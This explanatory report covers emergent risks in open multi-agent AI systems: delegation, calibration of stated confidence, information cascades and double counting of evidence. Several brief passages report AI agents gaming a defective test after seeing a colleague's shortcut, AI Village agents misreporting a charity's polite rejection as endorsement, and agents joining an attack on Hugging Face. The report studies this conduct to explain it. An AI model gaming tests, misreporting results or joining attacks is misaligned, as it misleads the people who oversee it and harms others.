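# Emergent risks in open multi-agent systems with shared uncertainty and task delegation

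## Agents, delegation and stated confidence

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs that work on tasks and affect one another. Researchers have studied such systems for more than two decades, often with robots in mind. Today the programs usually run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One program splits up a job, others do the parts, and they return their results as written messages. Many of these messages state a confidence level, such as "about 90% sure", which the receiving program must either rely on or check. These exchanges can cause problems even when every program works as its maker intended. The group can become more confident in a conclusion than the evidence allows, a mistake can grow as programs pass it along, and the system can behave in a way that nobody planned. Such problems are even harder to prevent in an open system, where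 programs from different owners join and leave.

### Agents and delegation

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to software that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a database, and feeds the results back to it so that it can adjust and try again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes this as a cycle of planning, acting and observing the outcome that repeats until the task is finished. It does not count a system without that cycle as an agent. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal.

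Suppose a firm that makes electric cargo bikes wants to know whether to start selling in Poland. An employee asks the firm's research agent, which acts as the orchestrator, meaning that it splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. It starts three more agents. The demand agent has to estimate how many cargo bikes Poles buy in a year, the price agent looks up what competitors charge, and the rules agent checks import duties and city subsidies. The demand agent finds no public sales count, so it delegates that part of its task to a fifth agent, which a Polish data vendor runs and rents out. The vendor's agent replies that Poles bought 40,000 cargo bikes last year, with a stated confidence of 90%. The demand agent bases its estimate on that number, and the orchestrator bases its recommendation on the estimate.

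A hand-off is any point at which a task, a result or a message passes from one agent to the next. Delegation is when one agent gives a subtask to another and relies on the result. Sub-delegation is when an agent passes on part of a task it was itself assigned, as the demand agent did.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), treats delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. It describes four options for an agent with a subtask: do the work itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, use an outside agent with an established record, or try one it has never worked with. The demand agent took the last option, which is the riskiest. The paper also sorts tasks by how easily the delegator can check the result. Code and mathematical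 proofs are easy to check, so they require little trust. Open-ended research is hard to check, and a sales figure from someone else's database is almost impossible to check without buying the database.

Agents can pass on mistaken instructions as well as mistaken results. Tomašev and colleagues use "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations, for the range of orders a subordinate carries out without examining them. In a chain where A instructs B and B instructs C, a wide zone lets a small misunderstanding of A's instruction reach C unchallenged. If the orchestrator meant cargo bikes only but the demand agent writes "electric bikes for the Polish market", the vendor's agent may act on the request without questioning it.

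### Why use several agents at all

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search, starts several subagents that search at the same time, and decides from their findings whether to search further. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that the group did 90.2% better than a single agent on its internal research test. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The group split up the list and found the answers, but the single agent, which searched one step at a time, failed.

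Much of that gain may come from using more computation, which parallel agents make easy, rather than from teamwork. In Anthropic's data, a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many. In a separate analysis of a web-browsing test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

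There are other reasons to divide the work. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) recommends separate agents where one subtask would fill another's working memory with irrelevant text, and where a single agent would have to choose among too many tools. For example, research on market trends in Asia and in Europe splits well because neither part needs the other's context. Separate agents can also check each other's work, with one producing a result and another testing it. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) counts this among the most widely deployed designs, but warns that a checker without explicit criteria will approve whatever it receives. Access to data is another reason, and probably the most durable one for connecting agents across firms. The bike maker uses the vendor's agent because the vendor has data that the bike maker does not.

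Delegation also has drawbacks. Anthropic's developers saw teams build elaborate groups of agents that lost context at every hand-off, which they compare to the game of telephone. In an early version of the research system, the lead agent gave instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage"; one subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. By October 2026 Anthropic was advising developers that using fewer subagents can improve quality as well as save time and money. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that few had deliberately connected agents across their business functions, with coding tools the main exception. More often, agents working for different people in one company came into contact by accident, through a shared document or calendar.

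### What makes a system open

The word "open" comes from older research on multi-agent systems. In a closed system, the number of agents is fixed and they all start together. In an open system, agents may join or leave at any time without having to notify the others, according to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017). Openness is also a matter of degree. *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) proposes measuring it by how much of the remaining system must be modified when an agent joins or leaves.

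In an open multi-agent system, the membership, the tasks and the agents' abilities can all change. *Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Soh and Doshi, 2023) calls these agent openness, task openness and type openness. The standard example is a wildfire, which *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) uses to test a method for training agents. Firefighters drop out when their suppressant runs low (agent openness), and fires start, spread and burn out (task openness). The website of the research project OASYS gives an example of type openness, in which a robot loses an ability through damage.

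All three can occur in the market study within a week. The vendor may withdraw its agent and a rival's may take its place. The employee may add a question about the Czech Republic. The vendor may also replace the language model inside its agent while keeping the agent's name and address. This last change is the hardest to handle because the old agent's reliability record no longer applies and the demand agent cannot detect the switch.

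A team of firefighting robots can be open in all these respects and still have one owner and one goal, but the agents in the market study do not share an owner or a goal. For the cases below, an open multi-agent system is one that agents can enter and leave and whose members need not share an owner, a design or a goal.

An organisation then loses several things it normally takes for granted. It no longer knows the members, because nobody can establish an outside agent's incentives, abilities or behaviour in advance. Reid and colleagues call this "counterparty opacity". It may also have no common rules to appeal to, since in the most open of their three tiers of governance no central party can issue identities or order a shutdown. Finally, it loses the complete record of how a decision was made. Even inside one firm, the reasoning is scattered across the agents that took part, but the firm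 can log everything and piece it together later. The bike maker cannot read the vendor's logs to do this, and the vendor never learns what happened to its 40,000.

### Stated confidence and calibration

The answer and the "90%" beside it do cross the boundary. The "90%" is a stated confidence, which is the probability or verbal degree of certainty that an agent attaches to a claim it passes on. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims turn out true. For example, about 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated agent makes with 80% confidence are correct.

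A single claim cannot show calibration one way or the other; it takes a tally. Suppose the bike maker had kept one for the vendor's agent (the numbers are invented):

| Stated confidence | Claims made | Claims true | Share true | Stated minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 31 | 62% | −2 points |
| 75% | 80 | 60 | 75% | 0 points |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | +20 points |

An agent's stated confidence roughly matches how often it is right at 60% and 75%, but not at 90%, the level at which a receiving agent is most likely to stop checking.

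The Brier score turns such a record into one number. For each claim, take the stated probability $p$, subtract 1 if the claim was true or 0 if it was false, and square the result. The score is the average over all $n$ claims, and lower is better:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. In the bottom row of the table, each of the 70 true claims adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the 30 false ones adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.7 + 24.3 = 25, and dividing by 100 gives a score of 0.25. If the agent had stated 70% on the same claims, it would have scored 0.21. Stating 50% every time would also have given 0.25, so the agent's overconfidence cancelled out the whole benefit of its knowledge.

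The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honesty. If a claim has a true chance $q$ of being right and the agent states $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The agent can influence only the first term, which is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. The second term reflects how uncertain the question was to begin with. The score therefore mixes calibration with difficulty and knowledge, so ranking agents by it is not quite the same as ranking them by calibration.

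Language models have tended to be overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, using a preregistered analysis plan. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, but their calibration varied greatly with difficulty. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and gave the chance that the guess fell within a certain number of years. In the hardest version, with a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% on average when the actual chance was 9.6%. On easy science and reading questions, most models were underconfident. This pattern is a problem for delegation because a receiving agent most needs accurate confidence estimates on hard subtasks.

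ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and got Brier scores from 0.103 to 0.367. Pure guessing among four options, with an honest 25% beside each guess, scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. They also stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but that finding is thin: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, and its Brier score equalled the winner's to three decimal places. The spread is more telling. A delegating agent that cannot see which model sits behind an outside service does not know whether a "90%" comes from the top of that range or the bottom.

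Newer models have replaced most of those in both studies, so the exact figures will be out of date. The tests also used multiple-choice questions with definite answers and asked for a number in a fixed format, whereas the agents in the market study write to one another in ordinary prose about questions that may never have a settled answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that a stated probability may partly reflect how the prompt phrased the question.

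Even a well-calibrated estimate can lose its stated uncertainty when agents summarize it. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich followed the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents running on various companies' models share a chat and pursue common goals. The agents regularly condense their memories to save space, and she found that the summaries preserved conclusions but could omit the doubts attached to them, so that after enough rounds "probably 40,000, though the source is unclear" can become "40,000".

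### Beliefs, errors and behaviour

Exchanges of this kind can go wrong in ways that need separate names, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A shared belief is a claim that many agents in a system use as a premise, and it is miscalibrated when the agents' confidence in it does not match the evidence. In the market study, the price agent finds the 40,000 figure in a trade magazine, which got it from the vendor, and also reports it at 90% confidence. The orchestrator treats the two reports as separate confirmations, although they come from one source, and enters the figure at 99%. That confidence is too high even if the figure is right. If the figure is wrong and persists because the agents keep reinforcing it, it is a false consensus.

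A cascading error is a mistake that spreads as later agents adopt it and build on it. The vendor's agent has counted every electric bike in Poland instead of only the cargo bikes, which number about 4,000. The demand agent multiplies the wrong count by an average price, and the orchestrator recommends leasing a warehouse based on a market estimate ten times too large. An error spread in a similar way in the AI Village, where agents built an online tool to help people check which benefits they could claim. The charity Heifer International turned the tool down in a polite and probably automated reply, which the agents recorded as a sign of approval. By the end of the campaign, Kozobarich reports, they were telling other prospects that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

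Unintended collective behaviour can arise even when no agent says anything false. For example, research agents at forty firms that use the same vendor might all follow the sensible rule of resending a request if the vendor's agent takes longer than a minute to reply. On a busy morning, the repeated requests would slow the vendor's agent further and trigger more repeats, until no firm gets an answer.

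### Why testing each agent does not settle the matter

An emergent risk is a possible harm that arises from interaction between agents and that tests of each agent alone cannot find. The orchestrator's 99% shows how this can happen. Suppose the vendor's agent and the price agent are both perfectly calibrated, so that nine in ten of the claims they make at 90% confidence are true. Both then pass a calibration test. The orchestrator also passes when tested on pairs of 90% reports from independent sources, because two such reports justify a confidence of about 99% if the claims were as likely true as false beforehand. The system still produces a number that is far too high, because the two reports the orchestrator received shared an origin that neither mentioned.

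The cascading error is a less pure case, because a good test of the vendor's agent might have caught the miscount. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that many of the failures they describe begin as single-agent failures that then spread or grow. More reliable agents would start fewer of them. But the test could not show how far the miscount would travel, since that depends on who receives it and whether anyone downstream compares it with something else. Kozobarich makes a related point about progress in general, that better models may make better workers without improving the workplace.

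In *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 summary of a longer study of multi-agent risks, Lewis Hammond noted that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system in a sandbox, with the agents configured as they will be in use, and running it for many rounds because some failures take time to appear. A firm can do this with agents it owns, but the bike maker cannot put the vendor's agent in its sandbox, let alone the agents of thirty-nine other customers, and the agents in the system may be different next month. For open systems, much of the evidence therefore has to come from less direct methods: mathematical models of how beliefs spread, experiments on small groups whose every message the researchers can read, and reconstructions of incidents.

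## The information cascade model: how sensible agents copy one another into error

The oldest of these mathematical models comes from economics and predates the language models it now helps to explain. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) seeks to explain why whole communities settle on the same behaviour, sometimes a bad one, and then abruptly drop it. It attributes this to information cascades, in which agents ignore their own evidence because the choices of earlier agents outweigh it. Everyone in the model reasons correctly, wants the right answer and has no preference for conforming. If such a group can still go wrong, fixing the individual agents will not be enough.

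### The set-up

Suppose bike makers across Europe each have a research agent, and the agents decide one after another whether to subscribe to the Polish vendor's data. At the start, the data is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Subscribing makes money if the data is sound and loses the same amount if it is not, so an agent should subscribe whenever it puts the chance of soundness above one half.

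Each agent runs a private trial on a few of the vendor's records. The trials are independent, and each gives the right verdict with the same probability $p > 1/2$. The agent then reads a public register that lists, in order, who subscribed and who declined, but not their trial results. If an agent judges both verdicts equally likely to be right, it flips a coin to decide whether to subscribe.

### Why the third agent ignores its own trial

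Let $p$ be 0.7. The first agent has only its own trial to go on, so it subscribes if the trial passed and declines if it failed. Anyone reading the register can therefore infer the result of the first trial. The second agent makes the same choice as the first if its own trial supports that choice. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel and the second agent flips the coin.

Now suppose the first two agents subscribed and the third agent's trial failed. Bayes' rule tells the third agent to start from even odds and multiply by how much likelier each piece of evidence is if the data is sound than if it is unsound. For the first subscription that ratio is 0.7/0.3. The second subscription is weaker evidence, because it might have come from a coin flip. With sound data the second agent subscribes with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and with unsound data it does so with probability 0.3 +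 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The third agent's failed trial contributes 0.3/0.7, so the odds are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.85}{0.65}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}=\frac{0.85}{0.65}\approx 1.31$$

which is a probability of 57%. The third agent should subscribe even though its trial failed. Had the trial passed, it would have reached 88% and subscribed as well. Its choice is the same either way, so the fourth agent learns nothing from it, faces exactly the same calculation and also subscribes. So does everyone after that. For a general $p$ the odds come to $(1+p)/(2-p)$, which is above 1 for any $p$ above one half, so the result does not depend on the choice of 0.7.

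If the first two agents make opposite choices, their evidence cancels out. The third agent is then in the first agent's position, and the process starts again.

### How often the group locks into the wrong choice

Say the data is in fact sound. A wrong cascade forms after two agents if both decline. The first declines if its trial fails, which has probability 0.3. The second then declines if its own trial fails (0.3) or if it passes and the coin goes against it (0.35), so the chance of two refusals is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. The chance of two subscriptions is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. In the remaining 21% of cases there is no cascade yet and the next pair starts afresh. Adding up all the pairs gives

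$$P(\text{wrong cascade})=0.195\,(1+0.21+0.21^2+\dots)=\frac{0.195}{0.79}\approx 0.247$$

About a quarter of all sequences lock into the wrong choice. The chance that no cascade has started after ten agents is 0.04%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other accuracies. Its last column shows how often a simple majority of 101 trials would be wrong if someone could collect them all.

| Accuracy of each trial | One agent alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong | Majority of 101 pooled trials is wrong |
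|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 43% | about 16% |
| 60% | 40% | 37% | about 2% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | under 0.01% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | under 0.01% |

At 70% accuracy, an agent that reads a register of any length does only five percentage points better than one that ignores it. Together, the agents hold enough evidence to settle the question, but they never share most of it.

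The model's agents do not become overconfident. An agent that arrives after ten straight subscriptions knows that only the first two are evidence about the data, so before running its own trial it puts the chance of sound data at 75%. An agent that mistook the ten subscriptions for ten independent passed trials would put it at 99.98%. That mistake is easy to make in practice, because "ten firms already use this vendor" is the sort of summary one agent gives another.

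The 25% figure depends partly on the assumption that undecided agents flip a coin. If they followed the result of their own trial instead, their choices would reveal more and the share of wrong cascades would fall to about 16%, though cascades would still form.

Small differences in skill can matter more than the coin. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the most accurate agent goes first, everyone else copies it. If the first agent is 71% accurate and the rest are 70% accurate, every choice depends on a single trial and the group is right 71% of the time. If the first agent is only 69% accurate, the second agent trusts its own trial instead, which adds a piece of evidence to the register, and the group ends up right about 80% of the time. It can therefore be better to let the best-informed agent choose last. Bikhchandani and colleagues doubted that people would fall into such an order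 on their own, but an orchestrator that assigns the turns could impose it.

### Passing on probabilities instead of choices

Suppose the register also shows each agent's stated confidence that the data is sound. A first agent whose trial passed writes 70%. The second agent writes 84% if its trial also passed and 50% if it failed, so a reader can tell which happened. In general, a passed trial multiplies the stated odds by 7/3 and a failed one divides them by the same number. After $g$ passes and $b$ failures the latest statement is a probability $P$ with

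$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{g-b}$$

and so it reflects every trial so far. After two passes, a third agent with a failed trial still subscribes, but it writes 70% where it would have written 93% after a pass. The number exposes the failure that the choice hides. If more failures follow, the stated probability falls below one half and the agents start to decline. No cascade forms. The 1992 paper draws the same contrast between seeing others' actions and seeing their signals, and cites a 1991 result by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the correct action when agents can choose from a continuous range.

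Rounding brings back a weak form of the cascade. If every agent rounds to the nearest 10%, then once passes outnumber failures by five, the next agent writes "100%" whatever its trial shows, and the group stops learning. But the group is wrong in only 1.4% of sequences, compared with 25% for bare choices. If the agents write only "probably sound" or "probably unsound", their reports convey no more than bare choices.

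All this relies on assumptions that an open multi-agent system may not meet. The agents must be calibrated. If the first agent writes 90% based on a 70% trial, a second agent that believes it and whose own trial failed will arrive at 79% and subscribe. The models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident by nine points on average, and models that debate one another can become more confident without new evidence, as a later section describes. The trials must also be independent, which they are not if two agents sampled the same records. Each agent must know how accurate its own trial is to state the right number. Readers must also know which earlier statements a new one already takes into account, which is clear in an ordered register but often unclear in a group chat.

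### Cascades among people

Anderson and Holt tested the model in 1997. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) lists theirs as the first experiment to document cascades. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and a second urn held the reverse. The experimenters picked an urn at random, and each participant privately drew a ball from it, which indicated the correct urn two-thirds of the time. The participants then took turns publicly guessing the urn for a cash reward, after hearing all the earlier guesses. A cascade formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which early guesses leaned far enough one way to make copying rational. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and extended it to majority decisions and to a version that rewarded conformity, modelled on proceedings in which people have an incentive to match one another's reports. They too observed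 substantial cascades.

A run of identical guesses does not prove that anyone ignored their own evidence, which may have agreed with the crowd. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) addressed this by asking participants for their beliefs as well as their choices. This separates a true cascade from a herd whose members act alike but would still change course if they received a strong enough signal.

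People in these experiments are not very good Bayesians. *Learning Through Imitation* cites a 2010 analysis by Weizsäcker of many such studies, which found that participants follow their private information more often than is good for them. Later work found a smaller bias, and one study found it only where the private signal and the crowd disagreed. In the model, this bias can help others. A person who follows a private signal when copying would pay better loses some expected winnings, but reveals information that later participants could not otherwise have learned.

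### Language models in the same position

Economists at the US Federal Reserve found language models even less likely to copy others. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a trading experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. Traders act in turn, and each sees the trading history and a private signal about an asset's value. Hansen and Lee gave four models, including two versions of Claude, instructions that mirrored those for the human traders. The models traded on their private information in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the settings, while the professionals did so in 46% to 51%. Cascades accounted for 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and around 20% of the humans'. When the models disregarded their signals, they traded against the market trend.

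This result is less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. First, a market price moves with each trade and so reflects much of what earlier traders knew, which removes most of the reason to copy them. The subscription register has no such price. Second, the models' reluctance to copy was partly a mistake. Their written reasoning showed that they gave the trading history too little weight, even where following it would have earned more. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximizing profit, the models joined cascades where that was the best choice, though still reluctantly. A developer who tunes an agent to perform well individually may therefore make it more willing to copy. The signals' labels also affected the models, which made very few rational decisions when red meant good news and green meant bad.

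*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), which stays closer to the 1992 set-up, gave a model a case to decide, one private clue of known accuracy, and the decisions of one to three advisers, each as accurate as the clue. In the medical version, the model chose between appendicitis and diverticulitis, and the accuracy was 66.7%; the legal version used 55% and the investment version 70%. If the advisers judged independently, then by Bayes' rule one opposing adviser exactly cancels the clue and two outweigh it. A model that always gives in to one adviser therefore copies more than the evidence warrants, and one that holds out against three copies too little.

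Results are very different when agents in a chain also read one another's arguments. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes agents that judge applications one after another. It defines a cascade as a case in which earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence in the application does. Large models, with 70 billion parameters or more, agreed with one another over 99.9% of the time and corrected an earlier error less than 0.1% of the time. The proposed explanation is that more capable models write more authoritative justifications, which makes dissent harder. Wording also affected decisions. When one agent described a risk as "slightly elevated but acceptable", the next agents denied 23% more applications than when they read the same data in neutral language.

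The agreement figure alone proves little, since copies of one model that read the same application would often agree without communicating. The near absence of corrections is more worrying. These agents mostly share the evidence and pass along an interpretation of it, which differs somewhat from the 1992 cascade model, where each agent holds evidence that the others lack. That difference, along with the choice of models and the presence of written arguments, may explain much of the gap between this result and Hansen and Lee's.

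Agents can also copy one another's conduct without an information cascade. Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026) reports on experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School in which coding agents faced a defective automated test and were told not to get around it. In one team experiment, 94% of the agents that had seen a colleague's shortcut accepted broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work. The agents that saw the shortcut accepted had accurate evidence that the grader would let it pass.

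### Breaking a cascade

Cascades are fragile, which is often the first objection to taking them seriously. A million subscriptions rest on the same evidence as the first two, so a little new public information can undo them. If agents' own trials are 70% accurate, a published audit that finds the data unsound needs to be right only slightly more than 57% of the time to make agents heed those trials again. A latecomer with a private test that is more than 75% accurate will also decline to subscribe if the data fails that test.

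Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, when signals are 75% accurate, the thousandth agent is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if one extra signal on average becomes public during the sequence, and to 98% with ten. Any public evidence helps once a cascade is under way, but noisy information released before anyone has chosen can leave some agents worse off, because it can make the first choices less informative.

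Because cascades are fragile, a wrong one is easy to correct if someone checks it. This fragility helps less if nobody commissions the audit because so many firms already subscribe, or if the damage comes before the correction.

A designer can also prevent the cascade by hiding choices at first. Suppose the register stays closed until eleven agents have chosen. Each of the eleven is right 70% of the time instead of up to about 75%, but everyone after them can see eleven independent choices, whose majority is right 92% of the time. The early agents lose a little accuracy so that later agents can gain much more. A rule may be necessary because agents would otherwise prefer to read the register before choosing.

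Researchers have begun to test similar rules on AI agents. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (9 December 2026) lists information cascades among five classic ways a group with a shared goal can fail even though each member acts sensibly. The others are the tragedy of the commons, in which members overuse a shared resource, the proliferation of rules, failures to coordinate, and free riding. Anthropic had observed four of the five in its internal systems, where teams range from a few agents to thousands. The researchers reproduced failures under controlled conditions and tested changes to rules, processes and incentives drawn from political economy, the study of how human societies make collective decisions. They are optimistic about fixing some of the problems this way, at least in the short run, but describe their results as only an early hint of which tools will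 work for agents.

A company can impose such rules on its own teams, but in an open system nobody can stop a bike maker's agent from asking the vendor for a customer list before running its trial.

### What an exact model can tell an analyst

The model assumes that agents act in a fixed order, which real agents rarely do. Its results still hold if agents see only their most recent predecessors, or only a running total such as the number of subscribers. But if all the agents choose at the same moment, none can copy another, and if they can choose when to act, each has a reason to wait for the rest. The best-informed agent loses least by going first, so it is likely to do so, and everyone else then copies a choice based on a single trial.

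Noisy early choices are a more serious problem. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes simulations of an experiment in which four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product. Some know the product's true value, and the others have to infer it from clues such as the waiting time that earlier purchases create. The paper points out that when the informed customers do not act reliably on what they know, their purchases stop carrying information. The later customers then fail to learn even if they reason well, and an analyst who watched only them would wrongly blame them for the failure.

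Modellers can avoid assuming perfect reasoning by measuring how an agent actually responds and using those measurements in place of Bayes' rule. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) did this for simulated social networks, where an agent sees how many of its contacts have shared a post and then chooses whether to share it too. Measurements of a single agent were enough to predict how far posts would spread, as long as they captured the right details. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it, but one that saw 20 of 100 did so far more often. Models that used only the fraction, which is 20% in both cases, therefore got the spread wrong. This method requires access to the agents, and the bike maker has access only to its own.

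The 1992 model shows that honest, competent agents can lock into an error even when communication works, and it identifies the changes that would prevent this. It cannot show that any particular group did so. When hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, their behavior resembled a cascade, but agents that share a model or a goal can also act alike without learning anything from one another. To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst needs to know what each agent would have done on its own evidence. This is almost impossible to recover afterwards for people, but an analyst who has a language model's logs can often rerun the agent with the same private evidence but without the earlier agents' choices, and see whether its decision changes.

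## Sensor networks: the same evidence counted twice

Agents that share probabilities instead of only their choices can avoid information cascades, but only if each recipient knows which earlier reports a new report already includes. Engineers who build tracking networks have spent decades studying what happens when recipients do not know this. In these networks, several vehicles or drones track the same object with their own sensors and exchange estimates of its position. They can become far too confident in those estimates, even if each one is honest and well calibrated. The cause is double counting, which means treating reports based on the same evidence as independent.

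### One measurement that comes back

Suppose drones A, B and C are tracking a ship in a narrow channel, so its position is a single number, the distance from the harbour. Drone A measures 500 m, with a typical error of 10 m. The variance, or average squared error, is therefore 100. B and C are in fog and see nothing. A sends its estimate to B, B passes it to C, and C sends it back to A without identifying its source. A now has two estimates of 500 m, each with a variance of 100.

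The standard rule for combining two independent estimates $x_1$ and $x_2$, with variances $P_1$ and $P_2$, is

$$\frac{1}{P}=\frac{1}{P_1}+\frac{1}{P_2},\qquad x=P\left(\frac{x_1}{P_1}+\frac{x_2}{P_2}\right)$$

A therefore calculates a new variance of 50, and its stated error falls from 10 m to 7 m although nobody has measured anything new. Each further round halves the variance again. After ten rounds, A reports a typical error of 0.3 m for a position that is still uncertain by 10 m.

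At that point new evidence barely changes A's estimate. If A's camera now measures 520 m, again with a 10 m error, A should move its estimate to 510 m. Instead it gives the new measurement a weight of about one thousandth and moves the estimate by 2 cm.

Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, simulated this failure with a truck and a car that track a van and exchange their estimates. When the van turns left at a junction, the car's estimate overshoots the turn, because double counting has made its tracker overconfident and it gives new measurements too little weight. This was a single run, but they describe the result as typical.

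People can make the same mistake, which Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2015) call "data incest" in *Online Reputation and Polling Systems*. In their example, a diner praises a restaurant online, and a second diner goes there because of the review and praises it too. The first diner takes this as confirmation and posts another good rating. They also analysed an experiment in which pairs of students judged which of two sets of circles was larger on average, with each student seeing the other's last answer. In 79% of 1,658 trials, an answer could have influenced the partner and then come back to the student who gave it. In 21% of trials, this pattern occurred and a student also changed an answer. The experiment cannot show that double counting caused the changes, because the students did not record their private impressions.

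Estimates can also depend on one another without any message going in a circle. Forsling and colleagues list three causes. Two trackers may have used the same information. The object they are both following may move unexpectedly, as when a van brakes, making both estimates wrong. Or their sensors may interfere with each other and produce related errors. Each cause has a counterpart in the market study. Two agents may read the same article, a sudden cut in subsidies may make both their forecasts obsolete, or they may run on the same language model.

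### Three reports of 80%

Suppose three agents each tell the orchestrator, with 80% confidence, that Polish cargo bike sales are growing. All three got this from the same trade magazine, and 80% is the right level of confidence in it. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If the orchestrator starts from even odds and treats the reports as independent, it multiplies them:

$$4\times4\times4=64,\qquad \frac{64}{65}\approx 98.5\%$$

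The correct probability is still 80%, because the second and third reports add no evidence. An orchestrator that regularly treats such reports as independent expects to be wrong about one claim in 65, but is wrong about one in five.

If the agents had used three independent sources, 98.5% would be correct. Now suppose the magazine justifies odds of only 2 to 1, and each agent has its own separate evidence, also worth 2 to 1. Each agent again reports 4 to 1, or 80%, but the correct combined odds are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1, or 94%. The same three messages can therefore justify 80%, 94% or 98.5%, depending on where the agents got their evidence.

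### Covariance intersection

In 1997, Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection, a way to combine two estimates when nobody knows how much they overlap. It changes the standard rule by giving the estimates weights that add up to one:

$$\frac{1}{P}=\frac{\omega}{P_1}+\frac{1-\omega}{P_2},\qquad x=P\left(\frac{\omega\,x_1}{P_1}+\frac{(1-\omega)\,x_2}{P_2}\right)$$

The weight $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1, and the tracker usually picks the value that minimizes the resulting uncertainty. Evidence that both estimates contain now counts only once. For drone A, the variance is 100 for any $\omega$, however many times the estimate comes back. Forsling and colleagues prove that if neither input understates its uncertainty, the result does not either, whatever the correlation between the inputs.

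Covariance intersection is safe but loses information. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the method is pessimistic because it treats all sources as fully correlated, so it cannot exploit independent evidence. If the fog clears and drone B takes its own measurement with a 10 m error, the combined variance should fall to 50, but the method leaves it at 100. When one estimate of a single number is better than the other, the method keeps the better one and discards the other.

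Covariance intersection does better when the estimates are precise in different directions. Suppose one drone locates a ship to within 1 m east to west and 10 m north to south, and another does the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a typical error of 1.4 m in both directions, while the standard rule would give 1.0 m if the drones' errors were independent. In that case the variance is twice as large as necessary, but the combined estimate is still much better overall than either drone's own.

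Roboticists still accept this tradeoff. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) uses covariance intersection for drones that track obstacles at sea, because the drones share starting assumptions and relay one another's information. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method gives a tighter guarantee for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown, though this does not necessarily hold for three or more. The guarantee fails if an input is already overconfident, which is a serious limitation for language models.

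### Pooling probabilities

Language agents usually exchange probabilities rather than positions and variances. There are two common ways to combine them without multiplying the evidence. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities $p_i$, and logarithmic pooling does the same with the logarithms of their odds:

$$P_{\text{lin}}=\sum_i w_i\,p_i,\qquad \frac{P_{\text{log}}}{1-P_{\text{log}}}=\prod_i\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}$$

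The weights $w_i$ add up to one. Applied to estimates with bell-shaped uncertainty, logarithmic pooling gives exactly the formulas of covariance intersection.

Both rules turn three reports of 80% into 80%. This is correct if the reports share one source and much too cautious if they are independent. Neither rule can produce a confidence higher than the highest one reported.

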